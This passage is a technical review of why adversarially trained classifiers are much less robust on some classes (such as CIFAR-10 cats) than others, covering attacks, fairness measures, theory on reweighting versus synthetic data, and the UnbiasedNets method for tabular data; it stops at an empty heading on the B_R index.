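# Using targeted synthetic data to narrow differences in adversarial robustness between classes

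## The gap in robustness between classes and how it is measured

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to label an input correctly after someone has altered it to cause an error. Researchers usually report it as one percentage for a whole test set, which can hide large differences between classes. A network may withstand most attacks on pictures of cars but fail under most attacks on pictures of cats, even if it was trained on equal numbers of each. One proposed remedy is to train on synthetic data, meaning inputs that a program generates rather than ones that people collect. The method identifies the classes on which the network fails most, generates more inputs for them, and checks that these inputs are realistic and correctly labeled. A smaller gap between two classes is not enough to show that this works, because the gap can shrink when the more robust class gets worse as well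 as when the less robust class improves.

### Attacks and adversarial training

An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) studied inputs with small changes chosen to do the most damage, and found that ordinary networks misclassify them with high confidence. They capped the change to any single pixel at ε, the perturbation budget. For small colour photographs, researchers commonly set ε to 8/255, or eight levels on the 256-level brightness scale used in image files. Such small changes do harm because their effects add up across many pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though the change to each input stays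 the same.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies this idea to neural networks. It takes the gradient of the loss L, the number that training tries to make small, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the input, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. Carlini and Wagner pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to produce the best possible attack. Their own attack, CW, is slower. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller FGSM-style steps and, after each one, moves the image back inside the budget if it has left it. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It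 runs two self-tuning versions of PGD and two attacks of other designs, FAB and Square Attack, and counts an input as robust only if all four fail.

Adversarial training uses such attacks as a source of training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM made one kind of network err on 89.4% of images; after Goodfellow and colleagues trained it on a mixture of clean and perturbed digits, the error rate was 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the practice its standard form as a min-max problem:

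$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. Training is the outer minimisation, which finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution D. In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner problem for each batch of images, and the network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed batch. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their network for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

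The expectation in the formula averages over examples regardless of their class. Weights that make the model vulnerable on cats but robust on cars therefore score the same as weights that spread the same total loss evenly across classes.

### The gap on balanced data

CIFAR-10 has ten classes with the same number of images in each. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, with 10-step PGD and attacked it with 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classified correctly under attack, was 71.9% for ship and 21.2% for cat, a gap of 50.7 points. Under a 100-step attack, the same training recipe averaged about 50% across all ten classes, which is not representative of either ship or cat.

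In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first asked whether differences in accuracy between classes were an accident of one set-up. They had fixed their questions and protocol in a proposal before running the experiments. They varied the dataset, architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and weight decay, listed each network's accuracy by class, and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. Across architectures, every similarity exceeded 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser or the schedule hardly mattered, with similarities above 0.97. The exception was MNIST, where two small networks had a similarity of only 0.64. Most of these comparisons used accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy) in ordinarily trained networks. Five adversarially trained ImageNet networks also had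 similarities above 0.92, and adversarial training generally made the differences between classes larger.

Benz and colleagues concluded from this agreement that the unevenness comes from the dataset rather than the model or the optimiser. They attributed it to resemblance between classes. The networks most often mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats. On CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes are grouped into twenty families such as people and reptiles, most confusions were between classes in the same family.

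Working independently, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) measured robust accuracy directly on six datasets in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. The largest difference between classes was about 6 points on MNIST, 40 to 50 points on four datasets of intermediate difficulty, and up to 80 points among a sample of ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, automobile was the most robust class and cat the least robust in all twenty combinations of four adversarial training methods and five attacks. They also attributed the differences to the dataset, and they tested this by changing the data rather than relying only on agreement between models.

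In one experiment they removed the dog class from the training set and trained again. Of the 200 cat images that an attack had turned into dogs, 119 became robust, meaning the attack no longer moved them into any wrong class. In another experiment they replaced the backgrounds of all 1,000 cat test images with plain white. Without any retraining, robust accuracy for cat rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. These experiments are better evidence than the similarity figures that the problem comes from what the images contain. They do not settle whether extra examples would help a class with close neighbours more than a class without them, which the case for targeted synthetic data depends on.

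Both groups also tried to make the weakest class more robust, and in both cases robustness fell elsewhere. Tian and colleagues relaxed the robustness penalty on dog images alone. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cat but fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dog, another weak class. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, Benz and colleagues raised the loss weight of every class that was below average and lowered the weight of every class above it. This reduced the gap between the worst class, cat, and the average robust accuracy from more than 30 points to about 15. However, cat gained only about 7 points, and more than half of the apparent narrowing came from the average falling from 48.8% to 40.2%.

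### Measures, and how a gap can shrink without helping anyone

Write r₁, …, r_K for the robust accuracies of the K classes. Three summaries recur in this literature:

$$\text{worst-class} = \min_k r_k, \qquad \text{class gap} = \max_k r_k - \min_k r_k, \qquad \text{NSD} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Worst-class robust accuracy is the figure that matters to an attacker free to choose a target. The class gap is the distance between the best-protected class and the worst. The normalized standard deviation (NSD), which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, report alongside worst-class accuracy, takes in every class and divides the spread by the average; lower means more even. For plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they give an average of 46.4% under AutoAttack,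 a worst class of 16.8% and an NSD of 0.385. (Experiments on small tabular datasets use a further index, B_R, whose definition belongs with them.)

Suppose that a network has three classes with robust accuracies of 70, 50 and 20%. A new training method changes them to 40, 35 and 20%. The class gap falls from 50 points to 20, and no class has gained anything. Writers on fairness call this levelling down: *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as enforcing fairness in a way that harms some group and benefits none. A method that instead lifted the weakest class to 35% and left the others alone would look like this beside it:

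| | Robust accuracy by class (%) | Average (%) | Worst class (%) | Class gap (points) | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70, 50, 20 | 46.7 | 20 | 50 | 0.44 |
| Levelled down | 40, 35, 20 | 31.7 | 20 | 20 | 0.27 |
| Weakest class raised | 70, 50, 35 | 51.7 | 35 | 35 | 0.28 |

The levelled-down network scores much better when judged only by the class gap. It also scores slightly better on NSD, even though NSD penalises a low average. Worst-class accuracy and the average both distinguish the two networks, but neither is enough alone, because worst-class accuracy would not reflect the 30 points that the best class lost, and the average can rise when the weakest class does not improve.

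The choice between an absolute and a relative measure can reverse a finding. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, audited 22 published robust models, 17 of them for CIFAR-10. They computed a certified score for each class without attacking the models. The score is a lower bound on the change needed to flip a prediction, and it rises with the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. Cat was weakest in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dog in the other four, which agrees well with the attack-based work. They also report that more robust models tend to have larger disparities between classes, which is true when disparity is measured as the best class score minus the worst. But their Gini coefficients, which measure relative inequality, show the opposite trend. The five CIFAR-10 models with the highest overall scores have coefficients between 0.105 and 0.142, and the five with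 the lowest have coefficients between 0.192 and 0.327. The two measures can differ because a model whose scores are all near zero must have a small range, however unequal the scores are in proportion.

Small test classes make these measurements noisy. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a robust accuracy of 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from the choice of test images alone. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class. In Zhi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack is 1% or 2% for all seven training methods, so the methods differ by at most one test image. For this reason, *FERD* (2025), a study of fairness in training small robust networks from larger ones, uses the worst tenth of classes instead of the single worst class on CIFAR-100, as Zhao and colleagues also do.

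### What a targeted method decides, and what would test it fairly

Every method that aims synthetic data at weak classes requires three choices. One is the weakness signal, the measurement used to identify those classes. It may be a count of misclassified inputs or a margin, meaning how far inputs are from being misclassified. If the signal comes from the test images, later evaluation on those images is unreliable.

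Another choice is the allocation rule, which converts the signal into a number of inputs for each class. The three classes above have error rates under attack of 30, 50 and 80%. With 2,400 synthetic images available, a rule that allots them in proportion to error gives the classes 450, 750 and 1,200, while even allocation gives each class 800. Real rules can be steeper or flatter than the proportional one, and a steep rule leaves the strong classes with few new examples.

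The remaining choice is how to check that the synthetic inputs are valid. A synthetic input helps only if it falls in the valid input region, meaning that it is realistic and belongs to the class on its label. The risk of invalid inputs is probably greatest for the classes that get the most synthetic inputs. If a classifier is less robust on cats because they resemble dogs, a generator of cat pictures may well produce some animals that a person would call dogs. Training on those pictures with the label "cat" then reinforces the confusion that the synthetic data was supposed to remove.

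The natural control for testing whether targeting helps is a network trained with the same number of synthetic inputs divided evenly among the classes, using the same generator and validity check. If the weak classes gain as much robustness under this even allocation, the weakness signal and the allocation rule have contributed nothing. Comparison with a network trained without synthetic data cannot isolate the effect of targeting, because extra data of any kind may raise robustness.

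Targeted allocation also changes each class's share of the loss, so a second control is needed. Adding cat images, for example, gives cats a larger share, but reweighting the classes can do the same without new data. Reweighting methods minimise a weighted sum, Σ w_k R_k, where R_k is the average loss of class k under attack and the weights w_k add up to 1. The control is a network trained this way on the original data, with each w_k set to the share that class k would have in the enlarged training set. Any improvement the targeted method makes over this control comes from the synthetic inputs themselves.

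The networks also need equal numbers of training steps. Doubling the training set doubles the steps in each epoch, and the length of adversarial training also affects the result. Zhi and colleagues describe an earlier finding that, as such training continues, the loss on test data first falls and then climbs steeply, while the loss on training data keeps falling. If a network has both more data and more steps than its control, the effect of the data cannot be separated from the effect of the extra steps.

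Weak attacks overstate robustness, especially for the least robust classes. When Tian and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD against a standard adversarially trained network, robust accuracy fell by 9.6 points on automobile and 16.2 on cat, which widened the measured class gap from 39.7 to 46.3 points. PGD can also overstate robustness. Against one of the defences, their PGD variant, which sharpens the network's output scores before computing the gradient, cut average robust accuracy by a further 10.3 points and accuracy on cat by 16.9, to 17.6%. Weak attacks can also make a remedy look better than it is. In the comparisons by Zhao and colleagues, one reweighting method raises worst-class accuracy over plain adversarial training by 7.1 points under FGSM but lowers it by 0.4 under CW. AutoAttack or an attack of similar strength is the sensible minimum for measuring the class gap.

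A single training run is weak evidence for claims about the worst class. Zhao and colleagues note that worst-class accuracy fluctuates considerably during training even as the average settles, so the result depends heavily on which checkpoint is evaluated. They choose the checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-class robust accuracy. This is reasonable if the images used for choosing are not the test images, but otherwise it favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. For plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report a worst-class accuracy of 16.8% under AutoAttack, while Zhi and colleagues report 18.8%. Different settings may explain part of this 2-point gap, but it is larger than the 1.4-point lead that Zhi and colleagues' method has over its nearest competitor on the same measure. Training several times from different random starts and reporting the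 spread would show whether a lead of that size is more than chance variation.

A fair test should include clean and robust accuracy for every class, before and after the intervention. Summary figures don't show which classes changed, and robust accuracy alone doesn't show the effect on ordinary inputs, which are most of what a deployed classifier receives. In the reweighting trial by Benz and colleagues, the spread between classes narrowed, but average robust accuracy fell by 8.6 points and average clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%.

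## Theory: why some classes stay weak and what extra samples can change

To find out why a class can stay weak on balanced data, theorists have used models simple enough to solve exactly, usually with two classes, a linear classifier and unlimited data.

### Equal numbers, unequal spread

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) analysed two classes of the same size, one with more widely scattered inputs than the other. Each input has d features. In the narrow class, every feature follows a normal distribution with mean −η and standard deviation σ. In the wide class, the mean is +η and the standard deviation is Kσ, where K > 1. The attacker may change each feature by up to ε, where ε < η.

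The best linear classifier gives every feature the same weight, so training only has to choose a threshold. The attacker's best move is to push every feature by ε towards the other class, which in effect shifts the two means to −(η−ε) and +(η−ε). Adversarial training therefore picks the threshold with the lowest average error for the shifted classes. At that threshold, the errors under attack are

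$$R_{\text{narrow}} = \Phi\big(B - K\sqrt{B^2+q}\big), \qquad R_{\text{wide}} = \Phi\big(-KB + \sqrt{B^2+q}\big)$$

$$B = \frac{2}{K^2-1}\,\frac{\sqrt{d}\,(\eta-\varepsilon)}{\sigma}, \qquad q = \frac{2\log K}{K^2-1}$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. (Xu and colleagues state the theorem for clean error, which has one more term inside each bracket.) Because q is positive, the wide class always has the larger error. A corollary compares this classifier with an ordinarily trained one: adversarial training raises the wide class's clean error and lowers the narrow class's.

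A case with one feature shows the size of the effect. Class A has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, class B has mean +1 and standard deviation 1, and the budget is 0.5. The attacker can shift A's centre to −0.5 and B's to +0.5. If the classifier assigns everything below a threshold t to A, the errors under attack are Φ(−(t+0.5)/0.5) for A and Φ(t−0.5) for B. Their average is lowest where the two shifted bell curves have the same height:

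$$\log 2 - 2(t+0.5)^2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}(t-0.5)^2 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; t \approx 0.12$$

The errors are then 10.8% for A and 35.2% for B, with a mean of 23.0%. The threshold lies on B's side of the midpoint because A's curve is higher than B's at the midpoint, so moving the threshold slightly towards B removes more errors on A than it adds on B.

The gap in error grows with the budget, from 7 points without an attack to 14 at a budget of 0.25 and 24 at 0.5. According to *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025), experiments by Ma, Wang and Liu in 2022 also showed that adversarial training with a larger budget makes the classes more uneven.

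Ordinary training would put the threshold at −0.17, where the errors under attack are almost equal, at 25.5% for A and 25.1% for B. In this example, adversarial training creates the gap in robustness because the average error under attack is lower when the two classes' errors are unequal. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues also found no gap in robustness before adversarial training, but only because the attack made the ordinarily trained network misclassify every image. Adversarial training then cut the error under attack to 34.3% for car but only to 82.7% for cat. Both classes became more robust, whereas B in the example became less robust.

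Clean error on CIFAR-10 only partly fits the theory. It rose from 11.3% to 34.8% for cat, as the corollary suggests for a hard class, but it also rose from 1.8% to 6.1% for car, where the corollary predicts a fall. One likely reason is that only the threshold can move in the model, while adversarial training also changes which features a deep network relies on. The model also describes a class's difficulty only by its spread, so it cannot represent a class like cat, which is weak largely because it is close to dog.

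### Unequal numbers and heavy tails

*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lets the features change and studies classes that differ in size instead of spread. Both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, and the majority class is R times as common as the minority. The paper measures the gap in clean accuracy, not robust accuracy. It finds that robustness has two effects. The first is that the linear classifier shifts towards features that survive the attack, which generally lowers clean accuracy for both classes. The second is that the weights shrink, so the classifier relies less on the input and more on how common each class is. This second effect moves errors from the majority to the minority. It vanishes when R is 1 and grows with R as long as no class's error exceeds 50%.

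In one of their examples, four features have means of ±1 and 48 have means of ±0.5, all with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.75, and the majority class is about 7.4 times as common as the minority. An ordinary classifier errs on fewer than 0.1% of clean inputs in either class. The best robust classifier ignores the 48 weaker features, because the attacker can reverse their signs, and misclassifies half of the clean minority inputs. By the same formulas, its error rates under attack are 93% for the minority and 0.6% for the majority. Equal class sizes would make both 31%, so adding minority samples would greatly reduce the minority's errors under attack but increase the majority's.

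The result changed when Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails fall off so slowly that extreme values are common. The ratio between the heights of two Gaussian curves keeps growing away from their centres, so some inputs are strong evidence for the minority class however rare it is, but for two Cauchy curves this ratio has an upper limit. Once R reaches 2 + 4D², where D is the largest distance between the class means on any feature, the ordinary and the robust classifier both assign every input to the majority class. The gap between the classes is then already 100 points, and robustness does not widen it. If the means are far enough apart for the given R, robustness narrows the gap by raising the majority's error and lowering the minority's.

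Their experiments, each run with five random seeds, showed both patterns. Whenever R was above 1, adversarial training widened the clean-accuracy gap on synthetic Gaussian data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the Gaussian data and MNIST, the widening grew with R. On CIFAR-10, it fell almost to zero at ratios of 5 and 10, because the ordinary network already had close to zero accuracy on the minority class. Hu and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 behaves more like heavy-tailed data, and their measurements found it more scattered than MNIST. They also report errors in a proof by Ma, Wang and Liu, whose finding about larger budgets therefore rests on experiments alone. None of this explains the gap on the full CIFAR-10 benchmark, where all classes are the same size.

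### When extra samples only change the weights

With unlimited data the learner already knows each class's distribution, so another sample from it teaches nothing. It can only change how much each class counts. Suppose that class k has n_k real inputs and m_k synthetic ones, and that the synthetic inputs follow the true distribution. Training then minimises the same weighted sum of class losses as a reweighting method, with weights

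$$w_k = \frac{n_k+m_k}{\sum_j (n_j+m_j)}$$

so using these weights on the real data alone would do the same. Copying has the same effect: as *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) notes, putting more weight on minority samples is equivalent to replicating them.

In the one-feature example, an even allocation of perfect synthetic inputs leaves the threshold where it was. Targeted allocation moves it towards A:

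| Weight on B relative to A | Threshold | Error of A (%) | Error of B (%) | Mean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 23.0 |
| 2 | −0.17 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 43.3 | 18.0 | 30.7 |

Counting B twice puts the threshold at −1/6 and closes the gap exactly, because the weight then equals the ratio of the two spreads. B's error falls by about 10 points, A's rises by more than 14, and the mean rises by about 2.3. Counting B three times makes A the weaker class and leaves a wider gap than the original one, so a steep allocation rule can overshoot badly.

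No choice of weights can help both classes here, and the same holds for any number of classes. Suppose a classifier has the lowest possible average loss. Another classifier with a lower loss on one class and no higher loss on the rest would have a lower average, which is a contradiction. Extra samples from known distributions can therefore lower the loss on one class only by raising it on another.

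This argument applies less strictly to deep networks, for two reasons. Training rarely finds the true minimum, and it minimises a smooth loss rather than the error rate, so in principle changing the weights could lower every class's error. However, an experiment by Xu and colleagues offers little support for this. They raised the weight on deer's boundary error, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly until an attacker alters them, to as much as 4.5 times that of the other classes. Deer's boundary error fell but its clean error rose, so much of the trade-off was between two kinds of error within the same class.

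Real generators are also imperfect. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies gaps between social groups rather than robustness. It first analyses the effect of perfect samples, which only reweight the groups, and then adds the effect of generator error, measured by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance for a class is 0.1, the error rate on its synthetic inputs can differ from the rate on real inputs by up to 10 percentage points. The paper also shows that making all groups equal in size need not give the best trade-off between accuracy and the gap. Its method searches for the allocation of synthetic samples that minimises the estimated gap while keeping accuracy above a set level, and it checks each candidate on real data.

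Reweighting can do more when the model is too simple for the data. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) studies measures of how well a classifier ranks inputs, which do not depend on the threshold. Extra minority samples bring no gain with unlimited data if the model can represent the correct ranking, but if it cannot, changing the class balance may lead training to a better one. These results do not involve an attacker, and nobody has established which case describes adversarially trained image networks.

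### Mixing inputs from the same class

Mixup, which creates a new training input as a weighted average of two existing ones, is a mild form of reweighting. *Learning Fair Robustness via Domain Mixup* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) averages only inputs that share a class, λx₁ + (1−λ)x₂. This keeps the class mean but multiplies the variance by λ² + (1−λ)², which halves it when λ is 0.5. For linear classifiers and Gaussian classes with equal spreads, Zhong and Tandon prove that adversarial training on mixed inputs narrows the gap in robust error between classes.

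With equal spreads, the gap in Zhong and Tandon's model comes entirely from unequal class sizes, so there is no gap to close when the classes are the same size. They also compute the errors on mixed inputs, which are easier to classify than real ones because they scatter less, and their formulas for the gap leave out a term common to both classes. Computing the errors on ordinary inputs still supports their conclusion. The threshold moves as if the ratio of class sizes had been raised to the power λ² + (1−λ)², so at λ = 0.5 a 9:1 imbalance acts like 3:1. This shift reduces errors on the minority class and increases them on the majority class.

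The same thing happens in the one-feature example, where the classes are equal in size but differ in spread. Mixing with λ = 0.5 moves the threshold to about −0.01. On unmixed inputs, the error under attack becomes 16.4% for A and 30.5% for B. The gap falls from 24 to 14 points, but A's error rises and the mean error increases by half a point.

Zhong and Tandon also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20. At a budget of 0.3, the error of the worst class fell from 12.7% to 3.8%, and the average error from 7.0% to 1.1%. The networks trained with mixup had a higher average error, 4.8%, at a budget of 0.1, even though a smaller budget gives the attacker fewer options. The only attack was FGSM, which probably missed errors that a stronger attack would have found. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the theorem carries over to deep networks.

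### When extra samples bring information

Real training sets are finite, so they give only a rough idea of where each class lies. With 100 real examples per class in the one-feature example, the estimate of A's centre has a standard error of 0.05 and that of B's has 0.1. Estimating B's centre as precisely as A's would take 400 examples of B. If the trainer collected them but kept each class's weight at one half, training would still aim to minimise the average error, and the learned threshold would land closer to the one that does so. Random error in the threshold raises the expected error of both classes, since both error curves bend upwards there. A more precise threshold therefore helps both A and B, which reweighting cannot do. This is the best theoretical case for giving a weak class more data, but it depends on the new samples adding information that the first 100 lacked.

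A generator fitted to the same 100 examples adds no new information about the class. If the examples average 1.1 instead of the true mean of 1, a simple Gaussian generator will produce inputs centred on 1.1, and drawing a million of them will not correct the error. Synthetic inputs can add new information if the generator has also learned from other data, if people check or label its output, or if someone builds known facts about the domain into it.

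The shortage of samples is more serious when the goal is robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) recounts two earlier results. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that, in a Gaussian model, robust learning can require far more samples than ordinary learning. A year later, Carmon and colleagues showed that unlabelled inputs can make up the difference if an ordinary classifier labels them. In the 2023 paper's own simulations, going from 10 to 100 real examples raised clean accuracy from 90.2% to 96.8% and robust accuracy from 68.4% to 82.4%. The Gaussian model behind this work has two mirror-image classes, so it cannot show whether the shortage is worse for a weak class than for a strong one.

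In practice, generators trained only on the original training set can greatly improve robust accuracy, as Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. Even unrealistic images drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution brought some improvement. These images cannot have added information about the classes, so they must have helped the network make better use of the training set.

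*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) lists three conditions that together are sufficient for generated data to help. The ordinary classifier that labels the generated inputs must be accurate enough, the generator must rarely produce inputs that fool this classifier, and it must produce realistic images often enough. The accuracy condition is least likely to hold for the classes that a targeted method would favour. Xu and colleagues report that an ordinary network misclassifies 11.3% of cats but only 1.8% of cars.

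### Why weights can fade while new inputs still matter

Reweighting and synthetic data also differ in their effects on networks large enough to fit all their training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) gave some examples more weight in the loss. This mattered early in training, but its influence faded once the network could separate the training classes. L2 regularisation (a penalty on large network parameters) and batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network) restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

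In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) argue that the effect of weighting fades because gradient descent favours large margins. In a simplified version of the argument, the margin m is the correct class's lead in score, and the loss on an example is close to e^(−m). Multiplying this loss by a weight w gives e^(−(m − log w)), which is the same as subtracting log w from the margin. Once the network classifies every example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores. The margins grow without limit while log w stays fixed, so the weight matters less and less.

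The effect of copying a training image should fade with long training, as the effect of weighting does, because copying an image is equivalent to giving it more weight. A synthetic image at a new point in the input space can change the final network, even if its generator had no outside information, because the decision boundary has to keep the image on the side that matches its label however long training lasts. For the same reason, a mislabelled synthetic image can do lasting harm.

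How far this applies to adversarial training depends on how well the network fits its attacked training images, which are much harder to fit than clean ones. If the loss on those images stays well above zero, class weights still affect training. The reweighting trial by Benz and colleagues suggests that this is often the case, since it raised robust accuracy on the cat class by about 7 points.

### The best synthetic data may differ from the real data

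Ouyang and colleagues show that synthetic inputs can be better for robustness when they come from a different distribution than the true one, which this section has so far treated as ideal. In their model, the classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ, equal sizes and equal spreads. A classifier trained on the real data labels the synthetic inputs, and the final classifier is the average of all inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. With enough synthetic data, the final classifier's clean error is lowest when the synthetic means are ±cμ for some positive number c. Its robust error is lowest when they are ±c(μ − ε**1**), where **1** is the all-ones vector.

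Subtracting ε from each feature's mean leaves the part of the signal that the attacker cannot cancel. If ε is 0.5 and two features have means of 2 and 0.6, the remaining parts are 1.5 and 0.1, so the second feature should get far less weight than its clean mean suggests. The formula works only if every mean exceeds ε. For a feature with a mean below ε, the best weight is zero, as it is for the 48 weaker features in the example by Hu and colleagues.

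A larger c, which puts the synthetic classes further apart, also lowers the error. For synthetic means of ±cμ and particular settings of dimension, noise and budget, Ouyang and colleagues prove that

$$\tilde n \;\ge\; \frac{288\,n}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

synthetic inputs are enough for an expected robust error of at most 0.1%, where n is the number of real inputs. Raising c from 1 to 1.5 cuts this number by a third.

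In their simulations, averaged over 50 runs, training on synthetic data alone with c = 1.5 gave 76.0% robust accuracy at the smaller sample size, compared with 65.6% at c = 1 and 68.4% for real data. At the larger size, the advantage over real data was only about one point. The simulations do not test the choice of direction, because they all used means of cμ. In the main one, μ and **1** point the same way, so subtracting ε**1** from μ changes only its length. The simulated generator also used the true μ, so its data contained information that a small real sample lacked and could give better results than that sample. A generator fitted to the sample would not have this advantage.

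Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to images by modifying diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many steps. At each step, their method adds a push that makes the images in a batch easier to tell apart. They trained a large network, WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack. Without synthetic data, its robust accuracy was 50.4%. Adding a million images from an ordinary diffusion model raised it to 59.0% or 59.9%, depending on the sampling method, and the push raised these figures to 59.7% and 60.0%. Across all six comparisons on CIFAR-10, the push changed robust accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.7 points. On a set of traffic signs, synthetic data added 10 points and the push added another 0.3, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

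The theory applies only loosely to images, because a deep network is not an average of its inputs and separating images in a batch is not the same as moving class means along μ − ε**1**. Separating the images also turned some of them into members of another class. Ouyang et al. report only average accuracies, so it is unclear whether the weak classes also improved.

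## Experiments on small tabular datasets: UnbiasedNets

In *UnbiasedNets*, Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues (2023) introduced a targeted method of the same name for small tables of measurements, such as medical records, where a person cannot spot the problem by looking at the inputs. They cite Benz and colleagues' conclusion that differences in robustness between classes come from the dataset, so they change the data and not the training algorithm. They do not use adversarial training on any of their networks.

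### Equal density instead of equal numbers

Common remedies for uneven data give every class the same number of training inputs. Random oversampling copies inputs from the smaller classes, and random undersampling deletes inputs from the larger ones. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates each new input for a small class at a random point on the line between two similar inputs from that class. ADASYN (adaptive synthetic sampling) does the same but adds more inputs where the small class is surrounded by other classes. None of these methods changes the data if the classes are already equal in size.

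Naseer and colleagues call a dataset balanced if every class has about the same density, meaning the average number of inputs per unit of volume in the class's valid input region. A class that takes up twice the volume therefore needs twice as many inputs. They argue that making the classes the same size is not enough, because when they did this to a leukaemia dataset by deleting random patients from the larger class, the resulting networks still misclassified one class more often under noise.

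This fits the earlier example with one feature, where class B scatters twice as widely as class A. Equal density there means two B inputs for every A input, which is the ratio that closed the gap exactly. With more features, the two ratios differ. If B scatters twice as widely in each of five independent features, its region has 2⁵ = 32 times the volume, so equal density requires 32 times as many B inputs. But a linear classifier that adds up the features still needs a ratio of only 2 to equalise the errors, because the sum is twice as scattered for B. A ratio of 32 would make A the weaker class. UnbiasedNets uses misclassification counts to decide how many inputs to add, and doesn't measure density.

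### Finding the noise that causes errors

The method starts with a trained network and a set of test inputs. It adds noise to each input that the network classifies correctly, and raises the limit on the noise until errors appear. The largest limit with no errors is the network's noise tolerance.

The noise can come from FGSM or from a model checker, a program that searches the possible states of a system for one that violates a stated property. Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) had already developed the second approach in *FANNet*, where they translated a network's weights and activation functions into a model for nuXmv, an existing model checker. For each test input, nuXmv looks for a noise pattern, such as +3% on one feature and −7% on another, that makes the network give a wrong label. It records each pattern it finds, then looks for another. If no such pattern exists within the noise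 limit, nuXmv can prove this, whereas a failed FGSM attack shows only that one particular change didn't cause a wrong label.

They applied FANNet to a network that diagnoses the type of leukaemia from the activity of five genes. Its noise tolerance was 11%, meaning that no combination of whole-number percentage changes to the inputs, up to ±11%, altered a correct diagnosis. Some patients were close to the decision boundary, while others were still diagnosed correctly with 50% noise. The network was more likely to misdiagnose patients from the class that made up only about 30% of the training data.

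Such proofs require a lot of computation. With five features and noise in whole-number percentages, a limit of ±11% allows about 6.4 million noise patterns per patient, and a limit of ±40% allows about 3.5 billion. *Scaling Model Checking*, a follow-up by the developers of FANNet, describes the original framework's scalability as limited.

The follow-up paper, *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (2023), also describes FANNet as probably the first use of model checking to analyse a neural network. In the UnbiasedNets experiments, the search covered noise from 1% to 40%, with a limit of five minutes per input. A search that timed out may have missed an error, so the error counts at high noise may be too low.

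The noise limit is a percentage of each feature's value, unlike the fixed budget ε in most image experiments. At 11%, noise can shift a reading of 2,000 by up to 220 but a reading of 200 by only 22. Noise can therefore be larger for a class with larger readings, and part of the gap between classes may come from this difference in noise rather than from the network.

### The B_R index

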